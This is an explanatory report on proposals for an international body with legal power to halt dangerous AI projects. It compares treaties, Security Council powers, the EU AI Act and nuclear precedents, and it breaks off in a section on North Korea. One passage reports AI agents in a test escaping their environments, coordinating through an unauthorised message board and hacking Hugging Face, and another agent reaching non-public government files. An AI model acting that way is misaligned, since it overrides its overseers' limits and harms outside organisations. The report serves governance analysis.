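# An international authority with legal power to stop dangerous AI projects

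## What an international power to stop AI projects would be, and where the idea stands

An international authority with legal power to stop AI projects would be a body, created by treaty, that could order a halt in any country to AI development it judged too dangerous. No such body exists. By early December 2026, UN members had set up a scientific panel and a recurring conference on AI. Leaders of about 30 countries had asked for an international institution with far weaker powers than such a body would have, and the UN Secretary-General had called for a common framework on AI risk within a year. People who favour a stronger body often take the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as their model, because its inspectors check that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into bombs.

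### The basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A stronger model will probably replace this year's frontier model next year, and any law that uses the term must allow for that. Developers make a model in a training run, the computation that fits the model's parameters (the many numbers that determine its answers) to data. They measure the size of a run by its compute, the amount of calculation it takes, in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as one multiplication. Developers test a model during and after training, then deploy it, which means putting it to use or letting customers use it.

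A stop order is a legally binding decision that an AI project must halt all or part of its training, testing or deployment. A developer can legally ignore advice, even a serious warning, but not a stop order.

A treaty is a written agreement that, as a rule, binds only the states that join it. States can use a treaty to create an intergovernmental organisation, such as the IAEA, which they govern through their representatives. Such an organisation normally deals with governments, so it would tell a government to halt an AI laboratory, and its decision would affect the laboratory only after the government acted on it. A supranational authority could directly order the laboratory to stop, because its decisions bind people and firms inside the member states without a further national decision. The European Commission can make such binding decisions in some fields. When it fines a company for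 fixing prices, for example, the company owes the money whether or not its home government agrees.

### A ladder of six powers

Politicians who call for "oversight" of AI can mean anything from requiring a yearly report to locking a data centre. The list below ranks six levels of power from weakest to strongest, using a dirty restaurant as an everyday example.

| Rung | Power | In a restaurant | In an AI project |
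|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Study risks | Scientists work out which bacteria make diners ill | Scientists assess what new models can do and how they fail |
| 2 | Set standards | A food agency fixes how cold a fridge must be | A body fixes which tests a model must pass |
| 3 | Inspect | An inspector puts a thermometer in the fridge | Inspectors examine a data centre or test the model themselves |
| 4 | Find non-compliance | The inspector's office rules that the kitchen broke the code | A board rules that a state or a developer broke the agreement |
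| 5 | Issue a stop order | The office orders the restaurant to close | The body orders a halt to a training run |
| 6 | Carry it out | Officers lock the door and fine an owner who reopens | Officials shut the computers down or punish a refusal |

A town can hold all six powers and use its police to enforce them. States rarely give one international body that much power. They can divide the powers instead, so that one body inspects, another judges, and the member states keep the last power for themselves.

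A government also gives up more at each higher rung. Studying risks takes money and some experts' time. Inspection lets foreigners see a company's most valuable secrets. At rung 5, the government gives up the decision itself, or at least its sole control over it. This is called delegation, a state's transfer of a defined decision to an international body.

Rung 5 has already happened within one country. According to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, the US government directed the AI developer Anthropic in June 2026 to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after concern about a reported way to bypass their safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody for 18 days. The directive was in effect a stop order for part of a deployment,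 and the company carried it out itself. No international body had the authority over Anthropic that the US government used to issue it.

### Why some people want the upper rungs

Governments identified the two main dangers of frontier AI at the first international summit on AI safety, held in Britain in 2023. The UK government reported that they agreed substantial risks might come from intentional misuse or from unintended problems in controlling the AI. Misuse means that a system obeys a user who wants to do harm. Developers lose control when a system acts outside the limits they set and they cannot reliably bring it back.

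At the next summit, in Seoul in 2024, 27 countries and the European Union were more specific about misuse. They agreed that a model able to give meaningful help to non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons could pose severe risks, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The signatories included the United States but not China. Campaigners behind the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a petition for international limits on AI, cite experts who expect meaningful human control to become harder to exert in the coming years. If those experts are right, an authority that states create late may be unable to stop dangerous projects.

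The leading example of lost control dates from July 2026, when OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own by running programs and using networks. A swarm of agents broke out of their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. This account comes from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, as summarised in the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). About 700 agents took part, according to CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot*. The Panel called the episode "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of a path to losing human control.

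OpenAI had not released these agents to customers, so a rule that applied only to the release of finished models would have come too late. To be useful in such a case, a stop order would have to cover testing, and perhaps training. The damage can also occur in other countries. In September the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had got into non-public files on Australia's Medicare statistics portal. A government review found that the agent had not reached sensitive personal data, Biometric Update reports, and Australian leaders said they were considering "law enforcement and legislative responses". OpenAI itself announced in October that it had resumed training its most advanced models, with tighter security and no internet access.

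Still, the break-in is better evidence for strict containment than for a power to stop. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, attributes the recent incidents mainly to engineering failures. Hinton and Bengio are far more alarmed, but they too asked for something short of a stop order. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that they and around 400 other scientists signed an open letter on 13 October calling for an international body to set containment standards and keep a registry of serious incidents. They also wanted developers to keep frontier models off outside networks at first, under independent oversight. If that would have contained the agents, rungs 1 to 3 were enough for this case. The case for rung 5 also requires believing that some developer will refuse to keep the standard, or that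 some model will be too capable for any containment its makers can build. The July break-in makes both easier to imagine but doesn't show that either will happen.

### Where the idea stands in December 2026

UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened a High-level Advisory Body on AI in 2023. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), did not recommend a new agency with enforcement powers, though the body's members thought that states might have to consider one if the risks grew more serious. According to *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the General Assembly established two weaker institutions in August 2025. These were the Scientific Panel, which assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments try to find common ground. More than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries came to the first Dialogue,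 in Geneva in July 2026.

The Panel is on rung 1. The Dialogue is hard to place on any rung, because it is a conference that sets no rules and has none of the six powers. Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped to secure both bodies, told Stokel-Walker that states can next review them in 2027 or 2028 and "potentially give it more teeth". He meant work on norms and principles, which would be a start on rung 2.

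On 21 September 2026, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched a joint statement on frontier AI. The statement, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), has 22 signatories, including Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, and leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries, among them Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. The signatories asked companies for mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, and asked governments for common standards and shared reports of serious incidents.

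Their third demand, which bears on a power to stop AI projects, is that UN member states build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". A capability threshold is a level of measured ability, such as help with building a biological weapon, above which a rule applies. Setting standards is rung 2. Enabling verification points to rung 3, though the institution could design inspection methods and leave the inspecting to others. Convening states is not on any rung, and the signatories did not say what governments could do once they met. They did not ask for a body that could find a state in breach or order a project to stop, and a call to "explore" does not commit anyone to building even the weaker institution they described. The Hindustan Times (2026) also reports that the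 statement is not binding, creates no agency and specifies no thresholds.

The United States, China, Britain and France were not on the list at the launch. Nine more countries signed soon afterwards, according to The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*, but the United States and China still had not signed by late October. Most frontier developers work in those two countries, so an institution without them would have few frontier projects to oversee. Two days after the launch, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

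Singapore went further than the Call it had just signed. On 26 September its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards, a treaty that would bind the states that joined. He pointed to the International Telecommunication Union for technical standards and to the IAEA for verification, which would put the scheme on rungs 2 and 3. By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration by the network Parliamentarians for Global Action supporting the plan and urging the General Assembly to open negotiations. Biometric Update notes that nobody has yet decided whether an international body under the convention would have its own enforcement powers or leave enforcement to national governments.

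When the Call's supporters met again by video on 28 October, they discussed measures lower on the ladder. CNA counts 22 countries and the European Commission at the meeting, while Cotidianul's *Inteligența Artificială, o prioritate de politică externă și de securitate* reports leaders from 31 countries. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, advised against starting with an "elaborate new international architecture". He suggested a rung 1 measure, a voluntary pilot for reporting AI incidents, modelled on aviation, where airlines and regulators study near misses. Experts from the interested states are also to discuss possible international mechanisms.

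France led a separate declaration in November, the Paris Call, which AI companies could sign as well as governments. The firms, including Anthropic and OpenAI, promised some independent testing, early warnings, and the shutdown of their own systems when things go wrong, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. This resembles rung 6, except that each firm decides for itself when to shut down. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law scholar at the University of Ottawa, didn't object to the contents but told Global News, in *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, that such a text "will never work" without regulators to follow it up. President Emmanuel Macron has since suggested a sanction of sorts. In a video message to the UN's Bridgetown summit, he argued that companies should have to accept the principles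 before they get access to markets, and put the number of backers at 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, dpa-AFX reports.

That summit, the Special Summit on AI Safety, took place in the capital of Barbados on 23 November. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that Guterres called on member states to develop a multilateral framework on AI risk within a year and support it with independent, credible oversight. dpa-AFX quotes a much weaker request from the same day, that states "begin discussions" on a framework. As a starting point, he proposed that countries agree on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). These proposals belong to rungs 2 and 3. The summit's own document, the Bridgetown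 Call to Action, is mostly about increasing investment in AI capacity in the Global South. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so the one-year deadline will fall to his successor.

Within two days of the summit, UN members split even over the UN's role in discussing non-military AI. The General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approved a Russian draft resolution supporting the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives 47 abstentions, while 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026) gives 42. China, India and Brazil voted in favour. The United States and the European Union objected, although the president of the European Commission had signed the Stubb and Støre statement two months before. The full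 Assembly is due to vote on the draft in December.

The Assembly will also hold an informal plenary on responsible AI on 15 December to gather political support for the next Global Dialogue in May 2027. Members don't pass resolutions at informal meetings, so opening negotiations on Singapore's convention would take a formal vote on another day.

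## Where binding power over AI developers could come from in law

Singapore's proposed convention would be a treaty, the most obvious way to give an international body legal power over AI developers. States have three other routes. The UN Security Council could order countries to act, using powers it already holds. A group of states could make supranational law, as the European Union does. Or countries could pass similar laws and each enforce its own, without a central body. At present, none of the four routes could stop a training run in the United States or China if the national government objected.

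Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, argue that the warnings from technology company leaders demand urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. Harold Hongju Koh was once the US State Department's chief lawyer. Silja Vöneky, a law professor in Freiburg, also wants negotiations to begin. In Sonntagsblatt's *KI-Rechtsexpertin Silja Vöneky*, she says that international lawyers can turn any red line politicians agree on into fairly watertight rules, but that they need the political will. She is probably right about the drafting, but the choice of legal route also matters because it determines who has to consent and whom an order would apply to.

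### A treaty that lets a body decide

A state normally joins a treaty by signing it and then ratifying it, which means giving its final consent to be bound. It can also consent in advance to later decisions made under the treaty. Members of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer, did this. If they can't reach consensus on tightening the timetable for a chemical the treaty already covers, a two-thirds majority can bind every member, including those that voted against the change. That majority must include most of the developing countries that vote and most of the developed ones.

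An AI treaty could use the same method. Its members would agree once that a board may issue stop orders, and the board would then decide each case. States sometimes accept intrusive powers. Vöneky points to the Antarctic Treaty, whose members allow unannounced inspections of their research stations because they share the aim of keeping the continent demilitarised. But they have much less money at stake in Antarctica than in AI.

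Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement on how treaties work, a treaty cannot bind a country without its consent. If 150 countries joined an AI treaty and the United States did not, the board would have no legal power over a laboratory in San Francisco. Members could refuse to buy the laboratory's models or sell it equipment, but the US government would have no duty to stop the laboratory. Developers in member states could also try to move their training runs to a country outside the treaty, unless their own governments forbade it.

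Some proposals accept this gap at first. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* would add a detailed protocol to a general treaty, and could also set up a council for political decisions, an agency to monitor compliance and a mechanism for settling disputes. Under the proposal, a core group of countries could adopt the protocol first, but it should eventually apply to every country so that none can impose unacceptable risks on the others.

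The board's orders would go to member states' governments, so it would usually also need national laws to bind developers. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a conditional AI safety treaty of this kind. According to *New AI safety treaty paper out*, the post announcing it, member states would bear final responsibility for enforcement, including pausing model development where the treaty required it.

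Suppose the board orders a halt, but the member state's parliament has never passed a law allowing its government to impose one. The state has broken the treaty, and under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties it can't use its own law as an excuse. But the laboratory can legally continue training.

The drafters also have to decide how much detail to fix in the treaty itself. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website If Anyone Builds It, includes specific numbers, but its notes describe them as guesses that would need revision. The notes add that a real treaty would plausibly leave such details out, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty left the specifics of nuclear inspections to agreements between each country and the IAEA. This is sensible for a technology that changes every few months, because countries would not have to ratify the treaty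 again whenever chips improve. But the most important decisions would then come after the national legislature has voted, and American courts have been reluctant to treat such decisions as law.

### What American law would do with a foreign stop order

A US president can negotiate a treaty but can't ratify it until two thirds of the senators present consent. If all 100 vote, 34 can block it. The Senate voted down the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999, although the United States had been the first country to sign it. A president can sometimes avoid the two-thirds rule by asking both houses of Congress to approve an agreement by simple majority, which is how the United States joined the World Trade Organization.

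Even with the Senate's consent, a treaty may not become law that an American judge will apply. Lawyers call a treaty self-executing if courts can apply it directly, and non-self-executing if Congress must first pass a statute. The leading modern case is *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). José Medellín was a Mexican citizen on death row in Texas, and the police had not told him of his right to contact his consulate. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to reconsider his case and those of other Mexicans in the same position. The United States had promised in the UN Charter to comply with that court's judgments in any case to which it was a party.

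The US Supreme Court accepted that the country had an international obligation to comply with the judgment, but held that Texas did not have to obey it because neither the treaties nor any act of Congress had made it law inside the United States. President George W. Bush had told the state courts to comply, but the justices held that he could not make the judgment domestic law by himself. Texas executed Medellín that August.

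Drafters could try to avoid this result by writing a plainly self-executing AI treaty. But *NRDC v. EPA*, a 2006 decision of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, would still be an obstacle. In that case, members of the Montreal Protocol had agreed that developed countries would phase out the pesticide methyl bromide by 2005, except for uses that the members accepted as critical. They later decided how much the United States could use and on what conditions. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the Environmental Protection Agency, arguing that the agency's rule allowed more than those decisions did.

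The group lost, even though the Senate had consented to the Protocol and Congress had passed legislation to carry it out. The judges held that later decisions by the Protocol's members were political commitments between governments, which US courts could not enforce as law. They reasoned that treating those decisions as law would raise serious constitutional questions, because an international body would be making American law without Congress.

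A stop order would have the same weakness. Suppose the United States ratifies an AI treaty and Congress passes a short law telling a federal agency to regulate developers consistently with it. The board later orders a Californian laboratory to halt a training run. Under the reasoning in *NRDC v. EPA*, the laboratory could ignore the order without breaking American law because the board made it after ratification. A campaign group that sued in federal court to enforce it would probably lose. The United States would be in breach of the treaty, and other members could protest or retaliate while the run continued.

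The ruling leaves open the possibility of an enforceable order. The D.C. Circuit, which hears many of the challenges to federal agencies, did not rule that Congress could never give an international decision legal force. It read the statute in a way that avoided the question, which the Supreme Court has not decided either. If Congress passed a law requiring developers to obey the board's stop orders, a court would have to face the constitutional question, and nobody can be sure how it would answer.

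It would be safer for Congress to give an American agency the power, or even the duty, to issue its own order whenever the board found a project dangerous. The laboratory would then be obeying American officials under an American statute, and could challenge them in an American court. That would fix most of the problem in *NRDC v. EPA*, but the agency might delay, a judge might suspend its order during the case, and a later Congress could repeal the statute.

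US officials can already act quickly under domestic law, as they did in June 2026 when they made Anthropic suspend foreign access to two models. Brian Egan, in a legal commentary in Just Security's *Artificial Intelligence Archive*, calls that measure an "export controls directive". Export controls mainly govern what foreigners can obtain, so they are not well suited to halting a training run that stays inside one American data centre.

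*Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states have AI agents built to follow the treaties those states have joined, which it calls a "self-executing commitment mechanism". This might restrain deployed agents, but it wouldn't stop a laboratory from training a model without the feature. States would still need a law requiring developers to build it in.

### The Security Council

The Security Council could act without a new treaty, because all 193 UN members have already agreed, under Article 25 of the UN Charter, to accept and carry out its decisions. The General Assembly, where every member has a vote, can mostly only make recommendations.

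The UN Security Council can impose binding measures, including sanctions and force, under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. It must first determine, under Article 39, that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. The Charter does not define a threat to the peace, and the Council has interpreted the term broadly. In 2014 it called the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security. An AI project that could help terrorists build a biological weapon, or that its developer could not control, would fit the term at least as well as the outbreak did.

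Once the UN Security Council has found a threat to the peace, it can impose measures short of armed force under Article 41 of the UN Charter, such as cutting trade and communications. The article's list of measures is open-ended, and in 1993 the Council used Chapter VII of the Charter to create a criminal court for the former Yugoslavia, so it could plausibly create an AI inspectorate or order a state to halt a project. If it considers such measures inadequate, it can authorise military action under Article 42.

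The Council has also used Chapter VII to make something close to worldwide legislation. Resolution 1373, adopted 17 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, requires every state to criminalise the financing of terrorism and freeze terrorists' assets. Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every state to adopt and enforce laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state groups. Earlier Chapter VII resolutions had mostly dealt with a particular country or conflict, but these two set general duties with no end date. Most of the states that had to change their laws had no vote on them.

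Resolution 1540 is a ready model for AI. The UN Security Council could require every state to make developers obtain a licence before training a frontier model, and to give its own regulator the power to issue stop orders. A committee could review each state's laws, as one does for Resolution 1540. That committee collects reports and helps states that want help, but it cannot close a laboratory or punish a government, and governments remain responsible for enforcing their own laws. *AI Red Lines*, a research agenda for people who want international limits on AI, lists a Security Council resolution among the agreements campaigners might prioritise, alongside a General Assembly resolution, a G7 agreement and a deal between two states or among a willing coalition.

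The veto is the main obstacle. A binding resolution needs nine of the Council's 15 votes and no vote against from any of the five permanent members: the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France. A state that is party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on settling it peacefully, but this rule doesn't apply to votes under Chapter VII. The United States and China, where most frontier developers work, could therefore each veto an order to stop a laboratory in their own country. The Council could still overrule a government that has no veto, such as Brazil's or India's.

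The Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda* finds irony in the UN Security Council's September 2025 debate on AI, because the Council's permanent membership still reflects 1945 and the technology moves faster than diplomats can agree. The membership is the more serious problem, since the Council can act in less than three weeks when its permanent members want the same thing, as Resolution 1373 showed. If the United States and China ever agreed on limits for frontier AI, and the other three permanent members did not object, the Council could extend those limits to every other country, but it can't act as a substitute for that agreement.

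A Security Council resolution would also run into the American obstacle described above. Under the United Nations Participation Act of 1945, a president can carry out Council sanctions by cutting economic relations and communications between the United States and foreign countries or their nationals. That power would help against a project abroad, but it would not clearly let a president halt an American company's training run at home, so Congress would probably need to pass another law.

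### The European Union's existing power

The European Commission already holds part of the power that an international AI authority would need. Its supranational powers come from treaties that the EU's member states ratified. In 2024 the European Parliament and a large majority of national governments passed the AI Act, which applies in all 27 countries, including any whose government might have preferred something else. Euratom, the European nuclear energy community, is based on the same kind of law.

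National authorities enforce most of the Act, but, according to JD Supra's *The EU AI Act*, the Commission has exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, which it exercises through its AI Office. The rules apply to any developer that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever it is based, so an American company must comply even though the United States never consented to the Act. The strictest duties fall on models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

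| Article | What the Commission can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | It sees only what the developer hands over |
| 92 | Evaluate the model itself | It needs a gap in the documents or a systemic risk to investigate |
| 93 | Request fixes, or the restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model | It can take a model off the market but cannot halt training |
| 101 | Fine the developer | A court can cancel or change the fine |

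When the European Commission evaluates a model under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, it can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code, and a developer that refuses faces a fine, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. If the evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk, the Commission can request measures to reduce it. It can also have a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to the text of the law in the European Commission's *Article 93*. Before requesting any of these measures, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company, in which the company can offer commitments that the Commission can make binding.

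The Commission's request to take a model off the market is in effect an order, because Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer that ignores it. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion would risk €1.5 billion. That is enough to make most companies comply. But a company that expected to earn far more by keeping its model on sale might prefer to pay the fine, and the Commission has no officers who could switch off the servers. The company can also go to the EU's courts, which can annul the Commission's decisions and cancel, reduce or increase a fine. A lawsuit does not automatically suspend a decision.

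So the Commission can issue something close to a stop order for deployment in Europe, but not for the work that comes before. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development on a model before its developer puts it on the market or into service. A laboratory could train a very dangerous model and use it only for its own research without giving the Commission a clear legal ground to intervene. The Act also excludes AI systems for exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, so a defence ministry's own project could fall outside it entirely.

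Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, notes that legal experts dispute whether the Act covers the summer's incidents, because the AI systems attacked outside organisations during the developers' own tests. The Act's exclusion for research and testing favours the companies, especially if they had not yet released the models involved. The Commission also has a respectable argument, because the exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and developers of systemic-risk models must assess risks from a model's development as well as its use. The Commission's case is much stronger if the systems ran on a model already on sale in Europe. The news site Arab48 reported in October that the EU's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle.

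So far the Commission has mainly requested information. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) says the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, but Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. One set of requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor their models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Arab48 reports that the recipients included Chinese companies. A request does not mean that a company has broken the law.

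In October, Virkkunen disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests for information after their models hacked outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny, the AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. If their answers are also insufficient, the Commission can begin an evaluation under Article 92. Public reports up to early December do not show that it has begun one, restricted a model or fined a developer under these rules.

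Virkkunen's reasoning, like the law, focuses on deployment. In cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, she said that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market. This is sound advice, but it would not have prevented the July break-in at Hugging Face.

A worldwide version of the EU model would also have to cover training, and its members would have to let an outside body give orders directly to their companies. EU states accepted this after decades of building a common market with a shared parliament and court. States joining a new global authority would have to accept such orders before its institutions had earned their trust.

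### Matching national laws

Countries can also coordinate without giving an outside body the power to decide. Each country passes a law with the same tests and penalties, and its own regulator applies them. Bank regulation works roughly like this. Regulators agree in the Basel Committee on how much capital banks should hold, but the agreement has no legal force in a country until that country writes it into its own rules.

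A national law has the advantage of being fully binding where it applies. An American regulator acting under an American statute avoids the difficulties in *Medellín* and *NRDC v. EPA* and can call on the courts and the police. A country can also apply its law to foreign developers that want to sell there. According to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr propose that India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members jointly limit access to their combined markets to companies that test models before deployment and accept independent audits.

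The threat would be serious, since few developers could comfortably give up all those customers at once. But it has the same gap as the AI Act, because controlling access to a market controls only sales. A laboratory could keep training if it was building a model for its own use, or if it could support itself with its home market and its investors' money. The countries could close some of that gap by refusing all products from any company whose training practices fell short, but they would then need a way to find out what those practices were.

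They would also have to act together when a case came up. The government response to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, shows how hard this is. After Grok produced sexualised deepfakes, major jurisdictions reacted within days, but each followed its own law and timetable, according to an article in Just Security. xAI responded by blocking the images only where they were illegal. That protected some people in the countries that acted, but a similar response might protect nobody from a model that escaped its developer's control, since the model could use the internet to attack computers in countries that had banned it.

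A shared statute would reduce the differences between countries but not remove them. Suppose ten countries each promised to block any model that gave substantial help with making a biological weapon. Their regulators could interpret the same test results differently, and one might wait while nine acted. The countries could add a clause that made one regulator's stop order take effect in all ten, but that would still delegate the decision to whichever regulator acted first.

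This route depends mostly on the countries where the developers are. In September 2026 President Donald Trump and the leaders of six American technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page text about internal controls and audits. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the US committee that screens foreign investments points out that the accord says what each company "should" do but doesn't legally compel any of them. When that committee negotiates with a company over a security risk, the law requires the resulting agreement to be effective, verifiable and enforceable. Congress could set a similar standard for frontier AI without a treaty. If China did the same, the two national laws would cover more frontier projects than a treaty among the other 191 members of the UN.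 However, either country could repeal its law whenever it thought the other was getting ahead.

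## What nuclear and chemical watchdogs have been able to stop

People who want binding limits on AI often argue that states have controlled dangerous technologies before. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) cite nuclear weapons and infectious diseases as examples. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü led the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) until 2018.

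The record partly supports advocates of an AI authority. Inspectors have caught governments cheating and have overseen the destruction of whole arsenals. But the IAEA, the usual model for an AI authority, can't order a country to stop a nuclear programme, and North Korea built its bomb after the agency's board had found it in breach. States never adopted the strongest plan for international control, which was also the earliest.

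### The plan of 1946

In early 1946 a US government committee led by Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, asked a group of consultants how the world could control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, the head of a public electricity company, chaired the group. Its best-known member was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs.

The consultants proposed an international Atomic Development Authority. According to the encyclopedia article *Baruch Plan*, the authority would have promoted research and been the sole owner of the technology. It would have controlled the uranium mines and run every plant that could make material for bombs. Countries would have done safer work, such as medical research, under its licence.

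The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946 recommended international ownership of dangerous nuclear plants on the grounds that inspection alone was unreliable. The same machines can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb. If countries could legally run them, inspectors would have to guess what each government intended. Under the report's plan, only the international authority could run them, so any national plant would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose. The authority would also rarely need a stop order, because it could switch off its own plants.

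Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed to represent the United States, presented a version of the plan with added penalties to the UN's Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. He demanded "immediate, swift and sure punishment" of violators, according to the text that Australia's foreign minister, Evatt, cabled home in *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*. He also suggested that the UN could hold individuals responsible, as the Allies were then doing with Nazi leaders at Nuremberg. His proposal would have barred countries from using their Security Council veto to escape punishment. Delegates applauded the speech, but TIME's *Faces to the Sun* reported that many privately called the veto clause "unrealistic".

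The Soviet Union objected to the veto clause and to the order of events. Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* shows that Baruch wanted the work to proceed in stages, each building confidence before the next began. The United States would therefore keep its bombs until the controls worked. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Smith (1946), the US ambassador in Moscow, reported that Gromyko wanted an agreement to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks. But the United States, which was quickly demobilising its army and feared Soviet troops in Europe, would not give up the bomb without adequate controls, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The Soviet Union abstained when the commission voted at the end of December, and the plan failed within months.

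A better timetable would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* notes that Stalin had begun a crash programme to build his own bomb in August 1945. Gromyko said forty years later that he was "certain that Stalin would not have given up" that bomb. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. Under the plan, the Soviet Union would have had to stop trying to catch up with the United States in a military technology, and to trust a new institution in which the United States had more friends.

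### What the IAEA can do

Eleven years after Baruch's speech, states created the IAEA, with far smaller ambitions. Its Statute, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), requires the agency to work "with due observance of the sovereign rights of States". Its inspectors check what countries do with their nuclear industries, which the agency does not own.

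Countries without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) promise not to acquire them and must accept the IAEA's system of checks, called safeguards. Each country declares what nuclear material it has and where it is kept. Inspectors then visit to weigh and sample the material, and they leave seals and cameras behind. If they suspect that the declaration is incomplete, the agency can demand a special inspection elsewhere in the country.

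Under Article XII of the IAEA Statute, inspectors who find a breach report it to the director general, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, made up of 35 member governments. If the board finds the state in non-compliance, it tells the state to correct the problem and reports the non-compliance to the Security Council. The board can make this finding by a simple majority of the governments voting, and no government has a veto, a feature that survived from Baruch's plan.

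The board's own penalties are weak. It can cut off the agency's technical aid and ask for the return of materials the agency supplied, and the full membership can suspend a country's rights by a two-thirds vote. A government that built its programme without the agency's help loses very little. The IAEA therefore reaches rung 4 of the ladder, finding non-compliance, and a small part of rung 6, because it can withdraw aid. Only the Security Council can issue a stop order, and five countries have a veto there.

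VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna, counted six cases of non-compliance up to that year: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. Romania reported itself after its dictatorship fell, and Libya had already agreed to give up its programme when the IAEA's board ruled it non-compliant. Iraq was the only case where inspectors used anything like force, and they reached rung 6 only after a US-led coalition defeated the country in 1991. The Security Council then ordered Iraq under Chapter VII to surrender its nuclear weapons programme, and in 1992 IAEA teams supervised the demolition of the main buildings at Al Atheer, where Iraqi scientists had worked on bomb design.

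### North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985 and brought its safeguards agreement into force in April 1992, nearly five years late, according to *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer, 1997). The country then showed inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium, a metal that can fuel a bomb, and said it had extracted all of it in a single operation in 1990. The IAEA's chemical analysis pointed to several operations, which meant North Korea had made more plutonium than it admitted.

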